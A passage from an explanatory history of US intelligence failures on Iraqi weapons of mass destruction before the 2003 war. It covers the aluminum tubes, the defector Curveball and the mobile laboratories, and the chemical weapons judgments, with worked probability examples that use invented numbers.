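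The CIA had sought another technical opinion before the meeting. A book passage reprinted in National Review defends the agency by describing a "red team" from Oak Ridge whose members had built centrifuges and judged the tubes more suitable for nuclear use than for anything else. The commission's account makes the review look much less independent. The team worked mainly from documents the CIA had chosen, though it also inspected sample tubes and, by the commission's account, heard a briefing from the Energy Department. It reported on 17 September, a day after receiving the documents. Its members' experience with centrifuges did not qualify them to judge whether the tubes suited rockets, and on that question they had the Army center's mistaken analysis in front of them.

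The Energy Department then weakened its own dissent by voting with the majority on reconstitution. The commission found that the other evidence behind the department's vote was very weak. Among the dual-use items, Iraq probably wanted the magnets for missiles, and nobody had evidence that it had obtained the balancing machines. The agencies wrote in the estimate that many staff at the planned magnet factory came from the old centrifuge program, but these people had worked on calutrons, where experience with magnets was essential. The "activity" at suspect sites was people continuing to do their jobs. The department also relied on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, to which no other agency gave significant weight.

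One former senior intelligence officer said the Department of Energy's position "made sense politically but not substantively." The department's analyst at the meeting denied that anyone had applied political pressure, but told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting." The vote on reconstitution was therefore five to one, although the five did not agree on the reasons. If the department had rejected the other evidence as well as the tubes, the government's best centrifuge experts would have dissented from the estimate's most important judgment instead of from one of its supporting arguments.

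The classified estimate contained long dissents about the tubes, and the summary for the president named the dissenting departments, Energy and State. In the unclassified paper, the agencies wrote only that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Readers outside the government could not tell from it that the Energy Department was among the dissenters.

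### From possible use to intended use

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes. In late 2001, the CIA told senior policymakers about this consensus and about the agencies' disagreement over the tubes' likely use. According to the commission, the agreement about what the tubes could do led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was restarting its program. That inference leaves out the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a centrifuge builder would be than a rocket factory to order these particular tubes.

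An example with invented numbers shows how much the match in dimensions matters. Suppose an analyst begins 80 percent sure that any strong aluminum tubes Iraq buys are for centrifuges. If Iraq is supplying its rocket factory, the probability that it orders the rocket's exact dimensions might be 90 percent. If it is building centrifuges, it can choose from many sizes, most of them better, so the probability might be 5 percent. The fact that the tubes can be used to enrich uranium means only that this second probability is above zero. After learning of the match, the analyst should be only about 18 percent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges. A suspicious analyst could argue that Iraq might choose the rocket's size as a disguise and raise the 5 percent to 30, but his confidence should still fall to 57 percent.

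The CIA, the DIA and the Army center considered that Iraq might be disguising the tubes' purpose, but they treated this as support for their view. The Army center called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets "a poorly disguised cover story", and inferred that Iraq was telling it because its leaders knew their nuclear plans had been exposed. The CIA sent policymakers a similar memorandum on 1 February 2003, four days before Powell presented the tubes to the Security Council, suggesting that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the agencies' dispute.

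Iraqis had certainly lied about the tubes. According to the passage in National Review, an Iraqi agent tried to get the seized shipment released by claiming that it was for race-car parts in Lebanon. But the import was illegal for any purpose, so an agent buying for the rocket factory had the same reason to lie as one buying for a centrifuge plant. Nor would any answer have counted in Iraq's favor, because the analysts who suspected centrifuges took its statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story and would have taken silence as concealment.

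The rocket explanation also had support beyond Iraq's own claims in 2002. Iraq had declared the rocket and its casings to the inspectors five years before American intelligence heard of the new order, and it had tens of thousands of the older tubes in storage. A real rocket program could still have been cover for a centrifuge program, but that claim needed its own evidence, and the agencies had no reports of Iraq buying the thousands of end caps and bearings that so many rotors would need.

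A CIA officer suggested obtaining the exact dimensions and specifications of the Italian Medusa rocket, to see whether the tubes might be for a rocket derived from it. The agency rejected the request in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges and thought it did not need the information. The commission called this a textbook example of closing an investigation too early. By November the Army center was reporting that attempts to get the specifications had failed, so someone had evidently decided to seek them after all. The CIA obtained and circulated them in November 2003, eight months after the invasion. The Medusa's specifications were slightly less strict than what Iraq had asked for and slightly stricter than those of comparable American rockets.

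The agencies' joint committee on atomic energy could have examined the dispute before anyone asked for an estimate. In the spring of 2002 and again that summer, it offered to hold a meeting. The committee says the CIA replied in early August that it was not ready to discuss its position, but the CIA says it proposed in August that the committee write an assessment. Congress asked for the estimate in September, and the meeting never took place. A meeting might not have produced agreement, since the two sides differed more about Iraq's intentions than about engineering, but it would have made the rocket analysts much less likely to keep working without the rocket's dimensions.

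IAEA inspectors investigated the purchase when they returned to Iraq. In March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The CIA did not change its view.

### What the Iraq Survey Group could not fully explain

The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the war that rocket production was the best explanation for the tubes. It found no design for a centrifuge with an 81 mm rotor. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, told the group that such a machine was possible but impractical. He also said rockets would have made a poor cover story, because Iraq had difficulty importing anything at all. Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm in diameter, a better size for centrifuges, and was using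 them to help make rockets. The former head of the centrifuge program had also kept a complete set of workable blueprints hidden at his home since 1991, so Iraq would not have needed to start with an inferior design if Saddam had ordered a restart.

But some facts did not fit the rocket explanation well. Technical drawings showed that the rocket program had often used tubes below the standards Iraq was now demanding from foreign suppliers. In the months before the war, the program was accepting lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while its buyers still looked for precise ones abroad. About a year before the war, its engineers had considered steel casings but rejected them because the rocket would have needed too much redesign. If cruder tubes were good enough, it was unclear why Iraq took such risks to import better ones.

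The Survey Group attributed the tight specifications mostly to fear and bad management. The head of Iraq's military industries made unreasonable demands and wanted quick results. The rockets were scattering too widely, and the engineers had no time to find out why, so they tightened the specifications in the hope that this would help. Some did it to look as though they were dealing with the problem. A military committee had also ordered a return to the original Italian design after years of improvised changes. Corrosion in badly stored tubes had caused misfires, which would explain why Iraq asked for a protective coating and careful packing. Other Iraqis blamed the scatter on poor propellant instead.

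These explanations come largely from interviews with people who had reason to play down any nuclear purpose. But Iraqi engineers had given the IAEA a similar account before the war, and its inspectors had traced the changes in tolerances through the factory's paperwork and matched them to the requests sent to suppliers.

A foreign intelligence service reported an inquiry made in August 2002 about tubes 84 mm across, which would not have fitted the 81 mm rocket. The CIA counted the inquiry as evidence for centrifuges. The Survey Group found no clear sign that Iraq was behind it, and CIA analysts told the commission that the larger size might have been a mistake. The same service was the only source for the estimate's claim that Saddam took a personal interest in the tubes, and two CIA officers disagreed about whether its representative had passed on a report or given his own opinion. The Survey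 Group found that what high-level interest there was concerned rockets.

By October 2004 the CIA's nuclear analysts had accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets. They had drafted a reassessment that summer, but the agency had still not published it in March 2005.

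## Curveball and the mobile biological laboratories

Analysts could measure the aluminum tubes, but for biological weapons the agencies relied mainly on what Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, had told German interviewers. In the late 1990s they judged only that Iraq could have such weapons. By the October 2002 estimate they were confident that it did, and that its program was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. According to *Case Study*, reports that Iraq was making germs in mobile plants were the main reason for this change, and nearly all of those reports came from Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) notes that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

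The idea of mobile plants was older than Curveball's story. A UN inspector suggested it in a 1992 memo, and in 1994 inspectors acting on an Israeli tip stopped ice cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. UNSCOM also found Iraqi military documents that mentioned "mobile fermentation". Iraq had made 30,000 liters of biological agent before 1991 and hid this until 1995. Analysts therefore had good reason to listen when Curveball claimed to have built the trucks.

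### From Munich to the October estimate

Alwan flew into Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa and asked for asylum, saying he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. At a refugee center near Nuremberg he changed his story. The fullest account of what followed is the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, based on interviews with about 30 current and former intelligence officials and other experts. Alwan now said he had worked at an engineering center in Baghdad that began a secret germ program in 1995. He said he had helped assemble a truck-mounted plant in 1997 at Djerf al Nadaf, a cluster of warehouses southeast of the city, and that an accident there in 1998 had killed 12 technicians.

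His information reached Washington in stages:

1. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. The interviewers usually worked in Arabic through a translator, but he sometimes spoke English and was learning German. The BND summarized the interviews in German.
2. A team from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich translated the summaries into English and wrote its own.
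3. The Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA's branch for human sources, sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies over the same period. The Los Angeles Times puts the number at 95.
4. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons intelligence, found the reports plausible. CIA artists made detailed drawings from his crude sketches.
5. The agencies used the reports in their joint assessments. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC was stating that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. A year later the agencies put the claim in the October estimate.

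The BND had stopped questioning Curveball a year before the estimate, so the agencies became more certain without hearing anything new from him. Some of the growing alarm came from analysts' calculation of how much agent seven mobile plants could make in six months of nonstop operation, although he claimed to have seen only one plant.

Some of Curveball's claims also changed as they were passed on. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had never claimed to have made biological agent or seen anyone make it, and that he did not know which microbe the trucks were for. British intelligence believed that the trucks could produce agent fit for weapons, but he had described only a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads. Lord Butler blamed incomplete German reporting for that mistake.

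The two sides also disagree about whether Curveball was present at the accident. The Americans thought he was, but the BND officer who supervised the case said Curveball had only passed on a third-hand rumor. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that in May 2000 the BND let an American doctor take Curveball's blood to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent. Either Curveball changed his story or the German officials, who were speaking after the scandal broke, remembered it in a way that suited them.

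### Nobody checked the man himself

Intelligence services are supposed to validate a source by establishing who he is, whether he had the access he claims, why he is talking and whether anyone controls him. The Defense HUMINT Service did none of this for Curveball. Its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated if analysts believed his information. But analysts working from written reports can judge only whether a story is consistent, technically possible and compatible with the access the source claims. They could not tell from the reports whether Curveball still worked at the center in 1995.

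In the October estimate, the agencies called Curveball a defector they "deemed credible". They apparently meant that the trucks he described could work as laboratories, but most readers would have thought they meant that he was reliable. When CIA officers complained in February 2003 that nobody had vetted him, a Defense HUMINT division chief wrote that he was "shocked" at the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. A subordinate replied that the CIA was "up to their old tricks", and accidentally copied the CIA on the reply.

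A Defense Department doctor on loan to the CIA took the blood sample in May 2000, but the test was inconclusive. He was the only American intelligence officer to meet Curveball before the war. The BND introduced the doctor as a German, and he kept quiet because he did not speak German well.

### The warnings

The table combines the accounts of the commission and the Los Angeles Times.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
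|---|---|---|
| From early 2000 | The BND would not let Americans question Curveball. It said that he spoke no English and hated Americans. | The DIA distributed his reports anyway. The CIA pressed for access from autumn 2002 and got it in March 2004. |
| May 2000 | The doctor noticed that he spoke excellent English and had a severe hangover. | The doctor told CIA colleagues informally. He put his concern in writing on 4 February 2003, and his supervisor answered that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. |
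| Early 2001 | The BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. | CIA operations officers told the CIA's own analysts, but nobody told analysts at other agencies. |
| 2001 | Two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took. | Analysts set the discrepancy aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. |
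| April 2002 | British intelligence wrote that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. | Analysts kept their confidence in him because of his technical detail. |
| Autumn 2002 | By Tyler Drumheller's account, a BND officer told him that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller headed the CIA's European division. | Drumheller says he passed this on. The CIA issued no formal warning. |
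| 19 December 2002 | Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. | A WINPAC analyst defended him and apparently won the argument. |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's Berlin station reported that nobody had been able to verify his information. | Colin Powell presented it to the UN nine days later. |
| 8 February 2003 | UN inspectors searched Djerf al Nadaf and found the wall. | American officials ignored the result. |

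Most of the early warnings concerned Curveball's behavior, including a hangover, and he could have behaved this way while telling the truth. The commission acknowledged that these signs pointed to instability more than to lying. A BND analyst said Curveball's vagueness had made him more believable, because a liar might have claimed to know more.

The wall was much stronger evidence against Curveball's account, because anyone who had assembled trucks in that warehouse would have known how they got in and out. A mistake of this kind was to be expected if he was inventing his story, but the analysts favored the explanation that Iraq had built a false wall across the route its own trucks needed to use, because Iraq had a record of deception. They reasoned in the same way about the failure to find any of the trucks. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker stated that "years of fruitless searches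 by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden."

Inspectors resolved the question about the wall in three and a half hours. The warehouse was locked, so the American microbiologist Rocco Casagrande crawled in through a metal flap, climbed over a heap of corn and scraped samples from the floor and walls. All tested negative for bacterial and viral DNA. The results meant little because the supposed accident had happened more than four years earlier, but the team also found that the building had no garage doors at the ends where Curveball had said they were, and that the wall was solid and six feet high.

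### Why the other sources added so little

The agencies attributed the claim about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball there were three, and each had supplied a single report.

Another asylum seeker told the Defense HUMINT Service in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable plants for making biological weapons. He retracted the claim in October 2003, but the service never withdrew his report. A different source had described mobile fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The commission also calls him problematic, but most of what it wrote about him remains classified.

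The third source had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted Saddam overthrown. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Soon after the DIA first questioned him in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service concluded that he was making things up, and in May the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice that he was a fabricator. By July analysts were using his report again. The report went into the October estimate and then into Powell's presentation.

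This happened because the service had sent the notice without recalling the original report or attaching the notice to it electronically. An analyst who found the report in a database had to remember that a notice existed and recognize, often without any indication in the text, that the report came from that source. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings at which Powell's staff and the CIA checked his material. He told the commission he had not realized that this man was the source of the information they were discussing.

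Analysts also thought they had confirmed parts of Curveball's story by other means. Satellite images showed that the buildings he described existed, and American contractors found that his design could work. But Alwan had once been an engineer at the center he described, so he would have known the buildings whether or not anyone made germs in them. A workable design showed only that he or someone he had listened to understood the equipment. When the WINPAC analyst said at one meeting that she had confirmed many of Alwan's details on the internet, Henoch replied that Alwan had got them there too, according to a participant quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

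The intelligence services also reassured one another. BND officials said the Americans had repeatedly told them that three or four other sources supported Curveball. In December 2002 the BND agreed to let Washington use his information publicly if it protected the source. The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, took this as a sign that the Germans trusted Curveball. A BND supervisor who watched Powell's presentation on television assumed the Americans "must have tons of stuff" from satellites and special forces. Officers from four countries had judged the reporting credible at a conference in 2001, but they were all assessing Curveball's account.

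### Why a hundred reports from one man count as one

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between many reports and many sources. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Iraq has mobile plants. A defector then tells her about them, and he is three times as likely to do so if they exist as if they do not. She should raise her estimate to about 43 percent. If three more equally reliable defectors, who have never met him or each other, tell her the same thing, she should be about 95 percent sure.

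Now suppose that all four reports come from the first defector. Once he has said that the trucks exist, the main uncertainty is whether he is honest, and his further reports are weak evidence of that. A liar who invented a truck can describe its pumps and tanks, just as an engineer who built one can, so each additional report has a likelihood ratio close to one. Even after a hundred reports, the analyst should be only about 43 percent sure.

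A long series of reports can still expose a liar, because he may eventually contradict himself or the facts, but only if someone checks his details against things he could not have learned elsewhere. The wall was the best such check before the war, and it counted against Curveball.

The number of reports still impressed people. When McLaughlin explained in April 2005 why he had believed the information was sound, he first mentioned that the source had produced close to a hundred reports, many of them highly technical. The commission saw a similar danger in the President's Daily Brief, where frequent articles on one subject could look like new confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

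### Whether the warning reached the CIA's leaders

Drumheller says he had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington in late September or early October 2002 to ask for access to Curveball. The German told him it would be a waste of time, because Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that the BND would deny all this if anyone asked officially. According to George Tenet's memoir, which Prados cites, the German later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

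Drumheller told the commission that he had informed his superiors, his staff and WINPAC, but had thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other sources. He says he realized how much depended on Curveball only when he saw a draft of Powell's presentation in January 2003. By his account, he crossed out the material and went to see McLaughlin, who replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also says he reminded Tenet of the problems by telephone the night before the presentation, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted.

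McLaughlin and Tenet reject this account. McLaughlin says he does not remember the conversation, which is not on his calendar, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. Tenet agrees that he called Drumheller that night but says he only wanted a phone number. He also says he never saw a letter the BND's president sent him in December 2002, again refusing access to Curveball. Prados writes that, according to Tenet, the cable containing the letter went no further than Drumheller.

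Several witnesses support parts of Drumheller's account. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying operations, and Henoch both remembered Drumheller telling them that he had raised the matter with McLaughlin, but they knew of that conversation only from Drumheller. Another officer recalled Drumheller saying that the Germans thought Curveball was a "flake", and said he had summarized the concern in an email to one of McLaughlin's aides.

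McLaughlin also reasonably objects that if the BND's representative had called Curveball a fabricator, CIA rules would have required someone to write a formal notice and withdraw some or all of the reports. Nobody did, and he says nobody came to him or Tenet to object after Powell's presentation either.

The surviving documents are milder than Drumheller's recollections. In an email to colleagues before the December meeting, Henoch wrote that Curveball probably had "some access" and had been "embellishing, a bit". After the meeting, McLaughlin's assistant drafted a memorandum that described Curveball as credible but noted near the end that the Germans might be downgrading their view of him. In late January the European division wrote to the same assistant that the BND "cannot vouch for the validity of the information".

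So McLaughlin's office knew at least that the Germans would not vouch for the reporting. McLaughlin remembers asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February 2003 and receiving strong assurances, so he had some reason to ask. The commission was confident that doubts had reached him in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case against Curveball. It noticed that the criticism weakened when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the agency. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed any of it to Powell.

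That finding does not support the more serious accusation by Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff, that Powell was deliberately misled. Tenet called such accusations "repugnant" in an interview (ABC News, *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion*). He maintains that he learned of the German doubts only in 2005, "too damn late" (UPI, 2011). Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister at the time of the invasion, told the Guardian that this was not plausible (Common Dreams, 2011).

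### The trailers and the admission

In April and May 2003, coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some components resembled those he had worked on. The CIA and DIA quickly published a paper declaring that the trailers were biological weapons plants. The paper called the Iraqi explanation, that the equipment made hydrogen, a "cover story". President Bush told a Polish television reporter, "We found the weapons of mass destruction."

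Specialists who examined the trailers disagreed with the original paper's claim that they were for biological weapons. The DIA ordered a review by 15 analysts, and only one, who had helped to write the paper, still accepted the claim. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers solely to generate hydrogen, which its artillery used to fill weather balloons. The Iraqis had given this explanation themselves, and their innocent explanation of the tubes was also correct.

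In the summer and autumn of 2003, the CIA investigated Curveball's background in Iraq, which it should have done before the war. A team that included one of his strongest supporters found his personnel file in a government storeroom in Baghdad. He had been a trainee engineer and had finished last in his university class, not first, as he had claimed. The engineering center where he worked had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said its germ program began. His relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the accident he described, and travel records later confirmed this.

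By the end of October 2003 the analysts had reported that Curveball's story was "all false", but their managers were not ready to abandon it. Some wanted the Survey Group to finish its work first, and according to WINPAC analysts, others worried about how a retraction would look to the agency's leaders and the White House. In March 2004 the BND finally let a CIA officer question Curveball. When he was shown satellite images of the wall, he could not explain it and suggested that someone had doctored a photograph. The CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service withdrew all his reports in May, 14 months after the invasion.

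Alwan may have based his story of a mobile weapons program on a real plan he had heard about. Records from the engineering center show that in 1995 Iraqi officials considered mounting seed-handling machinery on trucks, but installed it in warehouses like those at Djerf al Nadaf instead.

In February 2011 Curveball admitted to the Guardian that he had lied. He said he had seen a chance to bring down Saddam's government and was proud of taking it. The CIA had concluded that he wanted permanent asylum, and the timing fits that explanation better. He told the Germans about the trucks only after he applied to stay, and he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, once they granted him asylum. The CIA also found no evidence that Chalabi's group had coached him.

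## Chemical weapons and the reading of dual-use sites

No agency dissented from the chemical judgments in the October 2002 estimate, although two departments had dissented over the aluminum tubes. The agencies judged that Iraq was again making mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, and the nerve agents sarin, cyclosarin and VX. Yet they had not identified the main production plants, and a month later they admitted in a follow-up memorandum that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of Iraq's stockpile.

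US intelligence analysts had been more cautious before 2002. Through the 1990s they judged that Iraq could restart chemical weapons production within weeks, and through 2001 they reported no evidence that it had done so on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes them telling Congress in 1999 that they had no direct evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs, but thought it likely given Iraq's past behavior. According to *Case Study*, they changed their minds in 2002 mainly because of satellite pictures of trucks.

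### The tanker trucks

In the late 1980s and during the 1991 war, a distinctive kind of tanker truck regularly accompanied Iraqi shipments of chemical weapons. Analysts called it the Samarra type and took it for a decontamination vehicle. From March 2002, they saw trucks moving material in and out of Iraqi ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, they suspected from the presence of tankers and other signs that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons.

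Analysts were most suspicious of Al Musayyib, a Republican Guard barracks. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes pictures of a tanker in a small, secured storage area there, with cargo trucks coming and going. By the middle of the year the traffic had stopped and someone had graded the ground around the storage area. The grading could have hidden traces of chemical agent. Analysts also remembered that Iraqi officials had stalled UN inspectors at the barracks in 1997.

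A depot full of ordinary shells can look like one that holds chemical weapons. Ammunition is a fire hazard, so depots keep water trucks, and grading the ground is a common fire precaution. An analyst from the State Department's intelligence bureau told the committee that conventional munitions pose some of the same hazards as chemical ones, "so you need a fire safety truck." A DIA analyst said that the chemical program had used the vehicle before 1991, but that nobody knew whether it still did. In July 2002 the government's imagery agency had noted that the vehicle resembled another type, whose name is redacted in the published report. The agency concluded only that analysts could not rule out the vehicle as a sign of chemical weapons activity.

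Iraq also expected an American attack in 2002, which gave it reason to disperse its conventional shells as well as any chemical munitions. The DIA wrote that September that the unusual transfers suggested Iraq was distributing chemical munitions to prepare for an attack, but the agencies judged that most of the movements they saw that spring and summer were conventional. The agencies had also detected Iraqi units dispersing in expectation of an attack after 11 September 2001, and the CIA had found no evidence that those units' munitions were chemical.

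### The judgments that depended on the trucks

Analysts reached the claim of renewed production in four steps:

1. A Samarra-type truck at a depot means that the depot is handling chemical munitions.
2. The number of shipments means that Iraq has already distributed such munitions to its forces.
3. Iraq must therefore have added to its stockpile within the past year.
4. It must therefore have restarted production.

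They then named the four agents by considering which ones Iraq had made before and could still make.

The WMD Commission objected that the analysts had not carried the doubt at each step forward to the next. As an illustration, if they were 80 percent sure of each of the four steps, assuming the previous one was true, they should have been only about 41 percent sure of the whole chain. The third step was weak even on the analysts' own assumptions, because they believed that Iraq had kept some filled chemical munitions since before 1991, and trucks carrying chemical shells might have been moving that old stock.

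The human sources added little. The agencies gave the Senate committee seven reports that Iraq had resumed production, and analysts considered none of them highly reliable. One defector, a chemist, claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts dismissed this as absurd but accepted his report that Iraq had learned to stabilize VX. Another source described a castor-oil factory that could make sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, but decided that the factory could make both. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological weapons, which rested on Curveball.

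After the war, the imagery agency reviewed the pictures of Al Musayyib again, this time using interviews with the site's former commanders, and concluded that the pictures showed conventional maintenance and supply work. The Iraq Survey Group obtained two Samarra-type trucks from the area around another depot, Al Miqdadiyah, and found no signs that anyone had used them for decontamination.

The searchers also relied on the tanker trucks at first. According to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD*, they chose 26 of the 104 ammunition supply points around Baghdad for investigation using two main criteria: a tanker nearby and an artillery unit that could fire chemical rounds. If the tankers were not a sign of chemical weapons, looking for them did not improve the searchers' chances of finding chemical shells.

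### More pictures, more trucks

Truck activity at the depots also seemed to be increasing, but this may have been partly because the United States was taking more pictures. Until 2000, American imagery of Iraq had mainly supported the patrols over the no-fly zones. In 2001 and 2002 the amount collected on suspected weapons programs more than doubled. The United States expanded its coverage of Baghdad and suspect sites in March 2002, and analysts began to see the new activity that same month. Satellites had not regularly photographed Al Musayyib before then, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons, and the analysts were unaware of this gap in coverage.

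The table shows how this can mislead, using two imaginary depots where a water truck is visible one day in five, year after year. All its figures are invented.

| | Pictures in 2001 | Truck sightings in 2001 | Pictures in 2002 | Truck sightings in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot that satellites already covered | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Depot added in 2002 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 100 | 20 |

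Sightings rise fivefold, although nothing has changed at either depot. An analyst can see this at the first depot by dividing sightings by pictures, which gives one sighting for every five pictures in both years. The second depot has no earlier rate for comparison, so its ten sightings are not evidence of an increase.

The commission said only that it could not rule out this explanation for the judgment that Iraq had recently added to its stockpile. The Senate Intelligence Committee heard conflicting accounts of whether analysts had understood the change in collection. One who had worked on the plan to increase collection said that constant feedback had allowed colleagues to tell a collection bias from a real increase in activity. But two CIA analysts who covered the Middle East said they had not noticed any increase in collection. Neither was judging the depots, but an analyst who doesn't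 know that the number of pictures has doubled cannot correct for it. Some of the apparent increase in traffic may still have been real, since Iraq was preparing for war.

### How 100 tons went from a maximum to a minimum

The agencies had based their earlier stockpile figures on what UN inspectors could not account for. UNSCOM could not trace more than 1,500 metric tons of precursors, the chemicals used to make agents, or 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. In 1998 its inspectors also found an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran than UNSCOM had thought, so more might be left. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors keep the document, which made it look more important.

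In 1997 the DIA estimated that Iraq had 10 to 100 tons of chemical agent and precursors left. In December 2000 the agencies jointly estimated that it had 100 tons of agent or less. The October 2002 estimate was 100 to 500 tons, so its minimum was the maximum of the 2000 estimate.

The agencies explained the range in a footnote. They based the lower figure on "conservative" estimates of Iraq's precursors and production capacity, and on its motives and military needs. The upper figure was roughly the stock Iraq held at the time of the 1991 war, and took account of Iraq's limited means of delivering the agent. The agencies had no report of a stockpile of that size. They raised the estimate largely because of the suspected chemical shipments at Al Musayyib.

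A State Department analyst thought the upper figure had been worked out "very poorly". He did not dissent, because he considered the lower figure reasonable and "up to" 500 tons plausible. The key judgments, the part busy readers were most likely to see, did not direct them to the footnote.

The older figures also had a weakness. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) suggests that analysts may have assumed that anything Iraq could not prove it had destroyed still existed and still worked. Iraq destroyed weapons secretly and in a rush, which would have left gaps in its accounts. Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who supervised the destruction, told the Survey Group that in the summer of 1991 he received an order to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. He replied that this was impossible, and was told to use the air force and the missile force.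 His teams mixed 157 tons of a VX precursor into the soil near Fallujah, and forgot ten tons of a mustard precursor in Samarra for a month.

UN excavations accounted for about the right amount of the VX precursor, but other parts of the story remain unconfirmed, and the Survey Group acknowledged that it depended heavily on Bilal's word. It never determined what happened to the 550 mustard shells. Most officials said they had burned by accident near Karbala, but the former head of Iraq's military industries said Iraq had kept them. The missing shells amounted to about half a percent of the more than 100,000 chemical munitions Iraq had fired or dropped in the 1980s and in 1991. Poor wartime records could easily account for a discrepancy that small.

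UNSCOM found in 1998 that Iraq's mustard agent was of high quality, so any mustard shells that survived would still have been dangerous. Nerve agent did not last as well. The Iraq Survey Group judged that old sarin rockets recovered after the invasion had leaked and decomposed too much to be of much use to insurgents.

### The chemical plants

The agencies also judged that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons. Their main example was a pair of plants near Fallujah that made chlorine and phenol. Iraq had built them in the 1980s to supply its weapons program, and American bombing had badly damaged them in 1991. Both were running again by March 2000. Chlorine purifies drinking water and phenol goes into resins, but Iraq could also use both to make chemical weapons.

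| Evidence in the estimate | Why it looked suspicious | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| The chlorine plant was running | Imports and three other plants seemed to cover civilian needs | A national shortage of chlorine. Corroded plants could make it only in a water solution, and Iraq imported the gas from China with UN permission. |
| Iraq modified the phenol plant after inspectors left | It could now do illicit work out of their sight | A resin factory was importing phenol because local supplies were unreliable. |
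| Iraq was seeking precursors and equipment abroad | It had used some of the same chemicals in weapons | No evidence that its smuggling network had bought precursors in bulk. |
| Veterans of the old weapons program worked at the site | They knew how to make chemical agents | All 30 of the key weapons scientists it interviewed, out of about 60, denied any such work since 1990. |

The mistake about chlorine shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge what an economy needs. The agencies studied chlorine stocks at Iraq's water treatment plants, and CIA analysts calculated that one factory's output of 25 tons a day was more than water treatment required. But other industries also needed chlorine, and a shortage of it held back plastics production at Az Zubayr.

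The scientists had reason to fear prosecution, so their denials are weak evidence. But the agencies had overstated their own case. A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that "we don't think it was 'primarily'" for the weapons program, which had merely benefited from the rebuilding. Before the agencies issued the estimate, the DIA had proposed deleting "primarily", but it did not consider the word important enough to dissent over. The agencies also wrote that Iraq had "procured" chemicals for limited weapons production. Only one of the reports behind this claim described a completed purchase, and all the chemicals had civilian uses.

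The Survey Group found one project that it could not explain. Iraq was studying how to produce many chemicals domestically, and three of them, thionyl chloride, thiourea and a drying agent called DCC, could be used in an experimental method for making and stabilizing VX. The former head of the VX program said that plans to produce two of them proved that the government meant to revive the program. Another Iraqi weapons scientist pointed out that DCC could also be used to make medicines. The Survey Group called the interest in these chemicals suspicious but found no link to a weapons program, and none of the three had reached commercial production.

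The CIA eventually reviewed its chemical weapons assessments in a paper titled *Iraq: No Large-Scale Chemical Warfare Efforts Since Early 1990s*, which the Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) lists in an appendix.

### How common the same signs are at innocent sites

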